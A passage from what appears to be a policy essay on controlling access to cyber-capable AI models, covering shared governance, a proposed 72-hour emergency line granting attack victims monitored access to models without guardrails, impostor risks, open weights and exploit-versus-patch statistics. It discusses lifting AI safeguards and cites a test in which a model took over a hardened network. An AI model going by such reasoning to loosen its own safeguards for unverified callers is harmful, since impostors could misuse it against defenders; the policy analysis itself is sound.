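Dividing the work among several bodies looks better than giving it all to one. A legislature could require reasons for decisions, deadlines and published statistics. Developers would still decide individual applications, since they run the model and answer for its misuse. Sector bodies could recommend small operators, including non-members, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals. A security agency that objected to an applicant would have to send its objection in writing to the developer and the reviewer. The rules should name who is responsible for each duty, because in the Meltdown case every company could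 assume that another had told the government.

This would take time to set up, and Hurel concedes that standards bodies move slowly. She suggests that developers and governments agree now on basic disclosure and on criteria for a trusted user, and leave the formal standards for later.

### A 72-hour emergency line

Even a quick appeal is too slow for a company under attack. Dagher and Xiao used OpenCode's experience to argue for faster help. In Mint, they propose an American emergency line that would give victims about 72 hours of monitored access to AI models without guardrails. The government would help verify callers. The federal agency CISA has warned organisations of attacks more than 4,300 times since late 2022, and nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations use its free scanning service. Dagher and Xiao compare the emergency line to an existing programme that gives priority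 to essential telephone and data lines.

The 4,300 warnings come to about three a day. If every warned organisation had called and received 72 hours of access, about nine accounts would have been open at any time. Demand could be higher, because CISA does not know of every attack. One criminal gang, SafePay, broke into at least 600 organisations. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents, but it gave no total.

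A verification service also needs staff who can answer at weekends. Suisun City, a Californian city of 30,000 people, declared a state of emergency on a Saturday in August after a cyberattack forced it to shut down its network, and its dispatchers had to take emergency calls through the county's dispatch centre. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California city declares a 'state of emergency' after cyberattack on computer systems* (2026), the governor's office blamed federal cuts for weakening technical support, though the governor is a political opponent of the administration.

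Impostors are the more serious problem. Criminals who control the hospital vendor's email could call the line in its name. The agency could confirm that the company exists and is under attack, but the caller would be the attacker. The agency would have to call back on a number it recorded before the attack, or ask for a security key that the vendor had registered earlier. Organisations would therefore need to enrol before they are attacked, and the hospital vendor may not be among those CISA already knows. Dagher and Xiao note that lying to a federal agency is a crime. That should deter an American company from exaggerating, but it is unlikely to deter a gang abroad.

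If 50 of 1,000 callers were impostors and the checks caught 90% of them, five would get through, with 72 hours of access each. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over a hardened network, so each impostor could complete four such attacks in a row, or many more in parallel.

The proposed emergency line would be much safer if it kept most of the safeguards. OpenCode's models stopped when its team reached possibly malicious code, but analysing such code is ordinary work for a defensive tier. Victims rarely need to write new exploits during an attack. An emergency version of Defense Access would meet most of their needs and give an impostor much less to misuse.

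Dagher and Xiao wrote their proposal for Americans, so a clinic in Germany that used the hospital vendor's software could suffer the same attack and have no number to call. National response teams such as CERT Polska could vouch for victims in their own countries, and the transatlantic working group that the German Marshall Fund recommends could agree on the procedure. A journalist whose own government was the attacker would need another route, perhaps through an established response team abroad. The US government would also have to promise that no new export order would cut off foreign victims, or the foreign employees of American victims, during an emergency.

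The line would do little to stop the initial break-in. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine. The hospital vendor would get emergency access after losing control of its systems, but a scan in the spring might have prevented the attack.

### Doing without a gatekeeper

Opponents of rationing would abandon most of these rules because every application, appeal and reserved place takes time, and somebody still has the power to refuse. If a developer sold the model to everyone with safeguards, or published its weights, the hospital vendor would need nobody's approval. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that attackers will keep going whether or not the United States slows public access, so delay leaves banks, hospitals and utilities vulnerable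 for longer. Krikorian adds that openness has consistently favoured defenders because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better.

The filter on a hosted model with safeguards still restricts what users can do and may block the hospital vendor's work, although Anthropic says that reviewing code and patching known issues need no special approval. Open weights remove that restriction and let the vendor keep its code on its own machines, but nobody can recall them once they are released.

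The case for some delay depends on whether defenders can patch a flaw before attackers exploit it. CyberScoop reported Verizon's figures on more than 13,000 organisations. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives an estimate by Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident response business, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2018 figure for comparison.

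| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to patch fully (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
| Exploited on or before the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in early 2026 |
| Mean time to exploit (Mandiant) | 63 days in 2018 | Minus 7 days, so before the patch |

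VulnCheck's 80 days and Mandiant's minus seven measure different things. Mandiant's figure is a mean, which a few flaws exploited long before a patch existed can lower a lot, while VulnCheck's is a median, which such flaws hardly change. VulnCheck also counts the days until a flaw is added to the list of those known to be exploited, which may happen well after the first attack.

The gap between 43 and 80 days suggests that defenders usually fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but the median does not show the urgent cases. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, and attackers exploited roughly 200 of them within 31 days of publication. An organisation that takes 43 days to fix a flaw is too late for those 200, about 40% of the total. The organisations in Verizon's data also left about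 three quarters of known exploited flaws at least partly unfixed.

These figures support a short head start. If a model that writes reliable exploits reached everyone on the same day, attackers could use it that day, while a typical defender would need six weeks to install a patch. The figures do not support a long restriction, because extra months of secrecy would not provide more people to check and fix flaws. Krikorian argues that the shortage of people free to do this work is the main reason flaws stay open, citing Anthropic's count in late May of 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 patched.

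Some of the evidence is less alarming. The share of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell, and CPO Magazine points out that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the 2026 models were released. The decline in patching therefore began before those models.

A developer could let everyone use its model to find and repair flaws, but withhold exploit-writing until a published date. The hospital vendor would then get most of what it asked for without applying. Its 60 hospitals would still have to install the patches on systems that run day and night. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want AI systems that recommend other protections when an operator cannot patch. A hospital, for example, could disconnect its medicine-ordering system from the internet until it can install the patch.
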